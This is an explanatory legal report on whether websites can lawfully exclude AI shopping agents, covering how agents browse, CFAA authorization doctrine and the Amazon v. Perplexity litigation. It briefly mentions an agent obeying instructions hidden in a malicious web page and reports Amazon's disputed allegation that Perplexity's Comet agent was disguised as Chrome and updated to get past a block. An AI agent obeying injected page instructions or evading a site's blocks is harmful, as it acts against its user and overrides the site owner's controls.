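# Can websites lawfully keep AI agents out? Computer misuse law, scraping cases and terms of service

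## How AI agents reach websites and what a site can do about it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps. It can open a website, compare products, log in to its user's account and place an order. In this report, the user is the person who gives the agent its task, the developer is the company that makes or runs the agent, and the site is the website or online service together with the company behind it. Some sites don't want agents to visit. They may lose the advertising income that human visitors bring, worry about fraud and the security of their customers' accounts, or prefer to keep those customers to themselves. Amazon, for example, blocks Meta's agent Muse and has sued Perplexity, a developer whose Comet browser shops on Amazon for its users.

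A site that wants to keep agents out can put up technical barriers and go to court. In court, it would rely mostly on law that is older than agents: a 1986 statute against hacking, contract law, and a tort that protects movable property. American courts have applied these rules for years to scraping (using software to collect data from web pages), but they have only begun to apply them to agents.

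AI agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Meta's earnings call that a quarter of them use it daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200. These are Meta's own figures, and some people who set up an account may not use it. Internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, started in September for subscribers who pay $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI opened it to its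 $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

Agents are still only part of automated traffic. According to the web security company Cloudflare, AI bots made up 8.7% of all HTML traffic in 2025, a figure quoted in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). The paper uses "AI bots" to include the crawlers that gather training data.

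### One purchase, step by step

A user can tell an agent in a sentence of plain text to buy a water filter for less than $30. The instruction need not come right before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

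The agent's browser asks the shop's server for a page, as any browser does, and software converts the page into a form the model can read. That form can be structured text, screenshots or a combination of the two, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a security paper. The text may be the page's Document Object Model, which is the browser's outline of everything on the page, or the accessibility tree, a shorter outline that screen readers also use. In the experiments of *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an attacker, the model receives at each step the task, the page's address, its previous action, an accessibility tree with an identifier for each element, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots alone.

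From this the model chooses an action. The agents in *ANGLER* have ten types of action. For example, "click" takes the identifier of the element to press, and "type" takes the identifier of a field and the text to enter. The agent in *SCALECUA* instead names a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the software converts into a position on the screen. An automation tool carries out the click, the page changes, and the software captures the page again. This loop repeats until the agent finishes, gets stuck or decides to stop. When Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website, a task typically took less than three minutes.

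The shop can see only part of this activity. When the agent clicks on a product, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, but the screenshots and the model's instructions travel only between the browser and the developer's systems.

Browsing usually needs no account. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a court filing in support of Perplexity, point out that the vast majority of Amazon's pages are public. To order through Comet, Perplexity's browser, the user logs in on their own computer, and the password stays there. Amazon's server replies with a cookie, a string of characters that the browser stores and sends back on later visits so that Amazon recognizes the account. The agent's clicks then reach Amazon as those of a logged-in customer.

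When an agent's browser runs on the developer's machines, the user has to log in to websites through that remote browser. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent worked only on public pages, and the task stopped at any log-in or payment. Under the current version, the user types a username and password into a secure form, which passes them to the remote browser without showing them to the model. OpenAI then keeps the session open for later tasks until it expires. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the agent can keep working after the user has switched off the computer.

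If the shop already holds the customer's card, the agent can pay by pressing the order button and never handles the card number. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm before it makes a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Meta brought in the payment company Stripe to handle Muse's purchases from the start, and had to get Stripe to raise credit limits within the first week, Osmonbekov reports.

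### What reaches the site's server

A website can record a lot about each visit. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) sent agents to decoy websites and logged three layers of data. The first was network data, which included the IP address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the software that sends it. The second was the headers that come with each request. The third was the browser's fingerprint, a set of traits such as screen resolution, fonts and plug-ins that a script on the page can read. Scripts can also time a visitor's keystrokes and track the mouse. Much of this data depends on where the agent's browser runs.

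A local agent is one whose requests leave from the user's own device, even if a remote model tells it what to do. Comet works like this. McSherry and colleagues divide it into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and Perplexity's AI systems on Perplexity's servers, and say that only the browser communicates with Amazon. They wrote for one side of a lawsuit, but *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the appeals court described the path in the same way. Amazon's server therefore receives a request from the customer's own connection, with the customer's cookie attached. The browser itself reveals little about the agent. Wang and colleagues found that on the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use produced the same fingerprint, which mostly reflected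 the Mac.

A cloud agent's requests come from the developer's servers, and the fingerprint describes a computer other than the user's. In the same tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Manus, another cloud agent, usually appeared as a Linux machine with no fonts. Some developers deliberately make their cloud agents easy to recognize. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically so that sites can verify they come from ChatGPT.

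Dots are cloud agents, since each one gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Muse probably is too. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that its security system includes a virtual machine called "Muse Secure VM" and that Meta plans a version that would stop even Meta from viewing users' content, which suggests that the machine is Meta's. If this is right, the two big consumer launches of late 2026 differ from Comet in where the agent runs, the point that decided Comet's appeal. The same brand can cover both kinds of agent, though. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that runs inside an app on the user's computer, so ChatGPT can be a local agent or a cloud agent depending on which browser it uses.

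An agent can also use an interface that the site itself offers. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a site publish tools for agents, such as one that updates a shopping cart, so the agent doesn't have to find the right button on the page. In OpenAI's implementation, the tools work in the app's built-in browser, from the page and signed-in session that the user has open. The connection therefore looks like a local agent's, but the site has chosen which functions to offer. Offering tools does not keep the agent away from the rest of the site, because ChatGPT may fall back on ordinary browsing where a tool is missing. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, under which a customer's agent would deal with a business's agent instead of using the web page. Osmonbekov writes that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption because some businesses are wary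 of giving up their customer relationships.

### Technical means of refusal

The user-agent string is the line in a web request where the visiting software names itself. A site can set its server to reject requests that carry a particular name, but this blocks only software that gives its real name, because any program can send any name. Many agents also drive a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so they send the same generic string as many human visitors. Perplexity declined to give the assistant in its Comet browser a string that Amazon could have used to identify and block it.

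Robots.txt is a public file in which a site asks automated visitors to stay out of some or all of its pages, but it does not enforce the request. Many of the crawlers that collect data for AI models follow such files, while web agents often do not, according to earlier studies reviewed by Fayolle and colleagues.

Log-in walls, which require a username and password, stop anonymous scrapers but not an agent whose user has signed in. They still let the site identify and suspend account holders, and ask them to accept its terms when they sign up or log in.

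Bot detection tries to identify automated visitors without relying on what they say about themselves. A site can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for machines, or make the visitor's computer solve a calculation that takes little computing power for one visit but a lot for a million. It can also compare browser fingerprints and mouse movements with those of known bots. Agents built on capable models can solve many of the puzzles, and a filter strict enough to catch a local agent risks turning away paying customers.

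### Legal means of refusal

No single American statute tells a site when it may refuse an agent. Anti-automation law, in the sense of any legal rule that a site can use against unwanted automated visitors, is a patchwork, and its most feared piece is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. A site that sues under it has to prove five things, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's note, sets out:

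- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- it did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
- it thereby obtained information;
- the computer was a "protected computer";
- the conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss in total within one year.

Two of these rarely cause trouble, since almost any computer on the internet counts as protected and a loaded page counts as information. The hard ones for agents are access, authorization and loss. When a user gives an instruction, a model chooses the clicks and a browser sends the requests, it is unclear who "accesses" the shop's site. It is also unclear whether the user's permission is enough when the shop has refused permission. California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), defines access more broadly.

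The CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law. Prosecutors can seek a fine or prison, and a private company that has suffered enough loss can sue for damages and a court order to stop the conduct. The same wording applies in both kinds of case, so a reading that helps Amazon against Perplexity could also make an ordinary shopper who uses an agent an offender. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that this prospect worried the appeals judges.

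Lawsuits take years, so a site that wants to stop an agent immediately will ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids conduct until the case is decided. The site must show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Amazon obtained an injunction in March 2026 and lost it on appeal in August. Neither ruling settled the case, and Cooley stresses that the appeal judges assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far.

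The other claims do not require hacking. A site can sue for breach of contract if a visitor accepted its terms of service and then broke a ban on automated tools. LinkedIn ended its long fight with the scraping company hiQ with a $500,000 judgment after a court found such a breach, according to Ropes & Gray. A claim for interference with contract targets a developer that never accepted the terms itself but knowingly led its users to break them. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone else's movable property, and US courts have applied it to servers. Anti-circumvention law, part of federal copyright law, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

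These claims apply differently depending on how an agent connects to a site. Dots connect from OpenAI's side, which gives a site a better argument that the developer itself has entered its computers. Comet connects from a customer's laptop, so the customer may be the easiest party to pursue under both the terms of service and the hacking statute, but few shops want to sue their customers. An agent that uses a site's own tools has the site's permission, at least until it goes beyond those tools. For each claim, the question is therefore which kinds of agent it works against and whether it reaches the developer or only the user.

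## Authorization: whose permission counts, the user's or the site's

The CFAA distinguishes a visitor who enters a computer "without authorization" from one who "exceeds authorized access". Authorization here is permission to enter a computer system or part of it. A stranger who guesses a shopper's password has no permission to enter at all and so acts without authorization. A shop employee who may use the company's computers but gets into a payroll folder that her log-in does not cover exceeds authorized access.

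The statute does not settle whose permission counts when a customer sends an agent to a shop that has refused the agent access. The most relevant decisions predate AI agents and concern a police officer, two companies that scraped websites, and a start-up that wanted its users' Facebook contacts.

### Valid log-ins and forbidden purposes

American courts long disagreed about whether people who use a valid log-in for a forbidden purpose violate the CFAA. Appeals courts in Boston and Atlanta held that someone who broke a confidentiality agreement or a policy on database use could be liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read the statute more narrowly, as covering break-ins but not the misuse of information. Berzon (2022) recounts this split in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*.

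The Supreme Court took the narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His log-in gave him access, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access.

Much of the case concerned the meaning of the word "so". Under the statute, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with authorization and then obtaining information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover the circumstances, meaning an officer who could look up a plate for police work was not entitled to look it up for a bribe. Van Buren took it to mean "by using a computer that he may use". He could get license plate records from that computer, so on his reading the bribe made no difference to the CFAA charge. According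 to Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a majority of six, firmly rejected the government's reading.

Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. The Court also warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people for breaking computer-use policies.

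Under *Van Buren*, a shop cannot claim that a shopper with an AI agent exceeds her authorization simply because she enters her own account for a purpose the shop dislikes. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay published by the American Constitution Society, finds it still uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter or a site's terms can close a gate, but predicts that courts will read the metaphor narrowly.

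Another footnote connects authorization with authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials let her in. An analysis in Lawfare takes this as a hint that the test might depend entirely on authentication. That would help agents, because a customer who logs in has valid credentials whatever software she uses. A site could answer that the customer's credentials don't cover the company behind the software.

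### Pages that anyone can open

In 2013 the law still favored sites on pages that need no log-in, but it has since moved against them. According to Craigslist's complaint, a company called 3Taps copied all of the site's classified ads in real time and republished them. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter prohibiting it from accessing the website "for any reason", and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept accessing the site through other addresses and used proxy servers to hide its identity. In court, it argued that the owner of a public website has no power to exclude a particular visitor.

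In *Craigslist Inc. v. 3taps Inc.* (2013), Judge Breyer, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss Craigslist's claim. He accepted that a public website gives everyone permission to visit, but held that the owner can withdraw this permission from a particular visitor. He pointed to a neighboring provision of the CFAA that covers only "nonpublic" government computers. Because the general provision lacks that word, he concluded that Congress had not limited it to private information. He also distinguished a ban, which gives the visitor one clear rule to stay away, from rules on how visitors may use a website, which few people read.

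Nine years later the Ninth Circuit reached nearly the opposite result on similar facts. hiQ, a data analytics company, used bots to collect job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles, and sold employers predictions of which employees other companies were likely to recruit. LinkedIn had known about this for some time, as its representatives had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015. It sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in May 2017, within a month of its chief executive's announcement that LinkedIn planned to make more use of the same data. hiQ sued first and obtained a preliminary injunction that preserved its access. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction, the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again.

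Berzon sorted computers into three groups:

- computers open to the general public, where nobody needs permission;
- computers that require permission, where the visitor has it;
- computers that require permission, where the visitor lacks it, either for the whole system or for the part in question.

Public LinkedIn profiles belong to the first group. In the terms of *Van Buren*, they have no gate that LinkedIn could raise or lower. Berzon reasoned that if access is open by default, refusing one visitor is a ban, like a shopping mall's exclusion of a particular person, and not a lack of authorization. The statute's history supported this reading. Members of Congress had compared the offense to breaking and entering, and the original 1984 act covered only computers that the public could not reach. Breyer had relied on the word "nonpublic", but she read it as an attempt to protect government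 computers more fully, not as evidence that Congress wanted to cover public websites elsewhere.

This ruling did not finally settle whether the CFAA can cover public pages. hiQ risked going out of business without the injunction, so it only had to raise "serious questions" about the law. Appeals courts in other circuits need not follow the ruling. It also did not protect hiQ from other claims, and LinkedIn later won its breach of contract claim. Still, within the Ninth Circuit, *3Taps* is now a weak precedent for a site that wants to keep an agent away from public product pages.

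### Pages behind a log-in

An agent that places an order usually needs access to its user's account, and the leading precedent on such access, Facebook v. Power Ventures, favors the site. Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave it their Facebook usernames and passwords. In December 2008, Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, a photo or a status on that user's Facebook profile. More than 60,000 emails promoting Power went out through Facebook's system.

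Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1, tried to get it to join a program for outside developers, and then blocked its IP address. Power switched addresses and continued until late January. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that Power did not act without authorization before the letter, because it could reasonably think its users' consent was enough. The court held that Power violated both the CFAA and the CDAFA by continuing after the letter, which means Facebook could override its users' consent.

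In the judges' example, a woman lets a friend borrow the jewelry in her safe deposit box and gives him the key. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank throws him out and bans him, the key doesn't entitle him to return, because he needs the bank's permission as well as hers. Similarly, Power needed permission both from Facebook's users, who controlled their data and personal pages, and from Facebook, which controlled the servers that stored them.

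The court drew two rules from its earlier cases. Once a computer's owner has explicitly withdrawn permission, technical workarounds or a third party's help do not excuse further access. But breaching a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The court had explained in *United States v. Nosal* (2012) that such terms are vague and generally unknown, and that the owner can change them at any time without notice. A letter addressed directly to the user does not have these problems. Power's managers had also discussed in emails how to evade the blocks, which made the case easy.

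The footnotes in *Power Ventures* limit its usefulness to sites. Bypassing an IP block does not by itself create liability, because a blocked user may not know about the block or may think it was meant for a roommate. The court also declined to decide what happens if a site's terms contain a standard clause that automatically revokes permission after any breach. It told the trial court to count only damages from after the letter. But it held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because the campaign was his idea and he directed it. Founders of agent companies face the same risk if the precedent applies to them.

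### The site's argument against agents

*Power Ventures* gives a site the following argument against an AI agent:

1. The customer's account is behind a gate.
2. The site controls the gate.
3. The site has refused the agent.
4. The customer's consent therefore does not authorize the agent to enter.

The trial court accepted essentially this argument when it granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026. It found that continued access by agents may be unlawful once a website has prohibited it, even if the user has given permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (McCarthy, 2026) calls the ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents after *Van Buren*. The appeals court lifted the injunction on the ground that Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It did not focus on whether Perplexity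 had authorization (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026), so the argument remains undecided on appeal for AI agents.

**Does a shopping log-in create a private space?** At the hearing in June, Amazon argued that existing precedent clearly bars unauthorized access behind a password (Swift 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity case a test of ability to fit agentic AI*). The law professor Orin Kerr thinks the matter is less clear, in a blog post published a week later (Kerr 2026, *AI Agents and the CFAA*). He reads *Power Ventures* and *hiQ* together to mean that a site's limits matter if there is an authentication gate, and not otherwise. But in the earlier cases, the gate protected something private, such as the messages in *Power Ventures* or the police database in *Van Buren*. Many shops use accounts mainly to track customers, target advertising or calculate shipping. Kerr considers it an important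 issue whether a log-in for those purposes creates a private space, and he doesn't predict how the court will resolve it.

An Amazon account probably contains both public and gated pages. Product pages are public, but past purchases and full card numbers are in protected areas of Amazon's servers, as McSherry and colleagues acknowledge in their brief for Perplexity. The claim that a gate exists therefore seems strong for the order history but weak for a list of water filters that the customer views while logged in. The checkout page is harder to classify. It shows the customer's address and payment method, but these are her own details, and she wants the agent to use them.

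The bank example supports the site, but it is persuasive in large part because the visitor has a shotgun. Nobody would expect the box owner's permission to override a bank's decision to eject an armed man. A shop that refuses agents because it wants customers to see its advertisements is more like a bank that turns away the box owner's unarmed friend because it wants the owner to come in person and look at its loan offers. Perhaps the bank may do that too, but the example doesn't show it. Techdirt's *Appeals Court* objected to *Power Ventures* on similar grounds, asking why a user can't give a service access to her own data. The court's reason was that the data sits on Facebook's computers. That justifies giving Facebook some control, but it doesn't explain why Facebook's refusal should outweigh the user's consent whatever the reason for the refusal.

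**Whom has the site refused?** Ropes & Gray report that Amazon told Perplexity, before Comet's release, that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Comet's users received no such notice. If the law treats the customer as the visitor, she may know of the refusal only from the terms of service, and under *Power Ventures* breaching those terms alone is not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To withdraw her permission clearly, the site would have to write to her or suspend her account.

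### Friends, assistants, password managers and AI agents

Even if a site controls access and has refused it, whether the user's consent is enough depends on how the law treats people who enter with someone else's password. Kerr proposes an "agency test", which he first set out in 2016. If an account holder gives another person her password, he is authorized if and only if he acts as her agent, which in law means acting on her behalf, and he then has the same rights to enter as she does. Kerr takes the idea from physical trespass. In one case he cites, a business owner gave an employee the key to his home so that the employee could feed his pets. The employee later used the key for a different reason, and the court held that this was a trespass.

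Under Kerr's test, a friend who logs in to order a gift that the account holder has chosen is authorized, but not if he uses the same password to look through her past orders out of curiosity. Kerr's example of a visitor who fails the test is Rich, who bought a password from an employee of one of LendingTree's customers and used it for his own profit. *Power Ventures* leads to much the same result for the friend as long as the site has not objected. The judges compared the users' clicks to letting a friend log on to an email account. If the site sends the friend a letter objecting, he must stay out under *Power Ventures*, but under Kerr's test he should be able to enter for as long as the account holder can.

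Kerr gives an example with a human assistant. He set up a Gmail account for his students' assignments and asked her to collect them with his password. "Legally speaking, she was me," he writes. If Google wrote to the assistant to forbid this, *Power Ventures* read literally would make her next log-in a federal offense, even though Kerr could lawfully log in himself a minute later. Courts could avoid this result by limiting the precedent to helpers who also pursue their own ends, as Power did by promoting its own website. But the opinion doesn't draw that line, and most developers of agents have commercial ends too.

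A password manager stores the user's password and fills it in. It would be odd to treat its maker as an intruder because a site had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, since the user is plainly the one entering the site. A site could reply that a password manager stops once the user has logged in, while an AI agent goes on to read pages and press buttons. That difference is real but hard to fit into *Van Buren*, whose gates test concerns which areas a visitor can enter. The test does not obviously distinguish between a visitor who clicks by hand and one who uses software, as long as both stay within the areas that the log-in opens.

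An AI agent resembles all of these in some way. A local agent that buys the filter its user asked for does an assistant's work and, like a password manager, runs on the user's device. A cloud agent is closer to Power.com, because the developer's machines hold the user's logged-in session. Kerr's test would seem to allow both while they work for the user. It would be less likely to let the developer use the session to collect the shop's prices for its own purposes, which resembles the employee's second visit with the key.

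The test is harder to apply when an agent acts on its own initiative. A dot that notices a price cut and prepares a refund request acts for its user's benefit, though she may never have asked it to. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a malicious web page acts against her interests. Courts have long dealt with human assistants who exceed their orders, but the judges in the Comet appeal called the AI assistant a tool, not a person. It is unclear how far the rules on human agents apply to a tool, or whether the developer should count as the user's agent instead.

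### Whether a private letter can create a crime

*Power Ventures* is troubling because the CFAA is primarily a criminal statute. Once a company forbids access by letter, continuing to log in can lead to prosecution, even if it was lawful before. McSherry and colleagues object that this would give private companies a veto over how the public uses information that is already public. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns in a separate brief that journalists' and researchers' tools also often rely on users who voluntarily share access to their accounts. 3Taps gave the example of an invented website, dontvisitme.com, where anyone who clicked a link despite a notice on the home page forbidding it would commit a federal crime.

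Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Because the same wording applies in civil cases, the rule also helps a company that a site sues. Berzon relied on it in *hiQ*. Breyer did not, because he found no ambiguity. According to Swift, judges in the Amazon appeal asked whether the statute's age should help Perplexity under this rule.

Sites can reply that owners of physical premises have the same power. A shopkeeper can tell someone not to come back, and the police can arrest that person for trespass if he does. Breyer made this comparison, noting that some of the CFAA's legislative history refers to trespass law, where it is normal to enforce private decisions to exclude people through criminal law. He thought dontvisitme.com had little to do with 3Taps, which had received a letter addressed to it and then masked its identity to get around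 a block. As Courthouse News reported, he wrote that Congress should weigh any harm the law's breadth does to innovation or the openness of the internet.

Someone who has read a cease-and-desist letter cannot claim to be surprised by the site's objection. But the comparison with a shop works less well for agents, because the shopkeeper excludes a person, while a site that refuses agents still welcomes the customer and objects only to the agent she brings. A shop may forbid customers to compare prices on their phones, and may order anyone who does so to leave. A customer who refuses to leave may be trespassing, but her phone did not make her entry unlawful.

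In May 2022 the Justice Department revised its charging policy for the CFAA, which is now section 9-48.000 of its manual for prosecutors. Under the policy, prosecutors should not bring a charge merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website available to the general public. The department's examples included embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms. A shopper who uses an agent against a shop's terms, and has done nothing else wrong, is therefore unlikely to face federal charges as long as the policy lasts.

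The policy is less reassuring for developers. The department treats authorization as over once the recipient of an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter has understood it. This matches *Power Ventures* but is hard to reconcile with *hiQ* when the pages are public. The law firm Proskauer judged the revised policy not entirely consistent with *hiQ*.

The Justice Department's policy, *Justice Manual, Section 9-48.000*, appears to still be in effect. It was on the department's website in May 2026, and a law casebook for the fall of 2026 includes it. But the department can change it without Congress. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who could use California's CDAFA, or private companies, so it would not have stopped Amazon from suing Perplexity.

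### Questions that remain open for agents

Courts have not settled how a site must tell an agent to stay out. In both *3Taps* and *Power Ventures*, the defendant received a letter addressed to it, ran into an IP block and evaded it. Breyer expressly left later cases to decide exactly what a site must do to withdraw permission effectively. Agents make this question more pressing, because a site could post its refusal on the log-in page, where only the software might read it. Such a notice probably would not give the customer or the developer the knowledge that mattered in *Power Ventures*.

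It is also uncertain whether a site can admit agents on conditions and then use the CFAA to enforce them. Suppose a shop lets agents search its catalog but requires customers to check out by hand. The shop could describe this as a gate that closes the checkout to agents. A developer would call it a rule on how customers may use a page that is open to them, which after *Van Buren* is a matter for contract law. Breyer warned that a site cannot turn a policy on use into a restriction on access just by renaming it, and the developer seems to have the better argument if the customer's log-in opens the checkout. The same problem arises when a site offers tools for agents and an agent falls back on ordinary browsing. Wu (2026), in a commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, would presume that agents are authorized unless the site shows otherwise.

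Courts are most likely to face the conflict between the user's consent and the site's refusal again in cases about cloud agents, which run on the developer's servers. The appeals court could avoid it in Perplexity's case because Comet's requests came from the customer's own browser. If a developer's servers log in to a shop after the shop has told the developer to stop, a court in the Ninth Circuit will find it much harder to distinguish the case from *Power Ventures*.

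## Access: who enters the site when an agent acts

The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization, so Amazon's refusal of Perplexity matters under this statute only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. In most hacking cases nobody disputes who gained access, because the person at the keyboard broke in. When an AI agent buys a water filter, however, the user and the developer each do part of the work. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's note, describes Amazon v. Perplexity as the first case in which a federal appeals court has had to decide who accesses the shop's computers.

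### From the first warning to the injunction

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon alleges a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Perplexity would have had trouble denying that it was the visitor in that case. With Comet, both the account and the computer belong to the customer.

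Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Amazon says that it first detected Comet's agent in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on August 19, and that Perplexity released an update a day later that got past it. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string after Amazon had identified and blocked it.

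According to the complaint, Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, which made the agent look like a human customer (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). That alone is weak evidence of a disguise, since many agents send that string. Changing the string in response to a block would be much stronger evidence.

On October 31, Amazon sent Srinivas a cease-and-desist letter accusing Perplexity of violating both the CFAA and California's CDAFA (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). It demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and openly identify its agents. In a blog post from around the same time, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Amazon also said it had "repeatedly requested that Perplexity remove Amazon from the Comet experience." The two demands are connected because Amazon could block Comet's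 agent once the agent identified itself. Perplexity called the demands bullying and accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

Amazon sued on November 4 and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. The complaint argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon could point out that it had refused permission in writing and set up a block, and that the defendant had carried on. Power Ventures, the start-up that kept logging in to Facebook with its users' passwords, had lost on much the same facts.

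Judge Maxine Chesney indicated at the hearing that the decision was close, and granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, enters customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and that information from the accounts goes to Perplexity's servers. She also found that Amazon had spent far more than $5,000 in response, partly on employees' time building tools to block Comet, and saw irreparable harm in the prospect that Perplexity would continue. She did not require Amazon to post a bond, which would have set aside money to compensate Perplexity if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Her finding that Perplexity accesses the accounts "through" Comet was the one that failed on appeal.

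The injunction seems never to have taken effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer pause, and Perplexity appealed the next day. On March 17, the day it was due to begin, the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

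At the argument in Seattle on June 11, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that he also said much of the case turned "on the proper analogy". His analogy would have favored Amazon, but eight weeks later he joined an opinion that used a different one.

### Why the appeals court saw the user as the visitor

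On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Perplexity had argued that accessing a computer means gaining entry to it, and that none of its own computers had ever connected to Amazon's. It said that everything it learned about a customer's account came from screenshots sent by the customer's computer. It compared Comet's agent, called the Assistant, to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout, and nobody concludes that Apple has visited the store's website. Perplexity added that software has no intent apart from what its user directs, so any intent to access Amazon belonged to the user.

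Amazon answered that the Assistant, unlike Safari, decides what to do next. Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and the decisions came from Perplexity's servers. On this view, it makes no difference that the decisions reach Amazon through a customer's laptop.

Smith took the word "whoever" to mean a person, citing a statutory definition that includes companies as well as individuals. (The definition comes from the federal code's chapter on firearms, but the general definition for federal statutes is nearly the same, so the choice makes little difference.) He wrote that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced it is. Perplexity and a shopper can therefore violate the CFAA, but the Assistant cannot.

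The Assistant is not a person, but someone can still enter a computer by using a tool, so the court had to ask whether Perplexity uses the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. For the meaning of entry, Smith turned to *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry, so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

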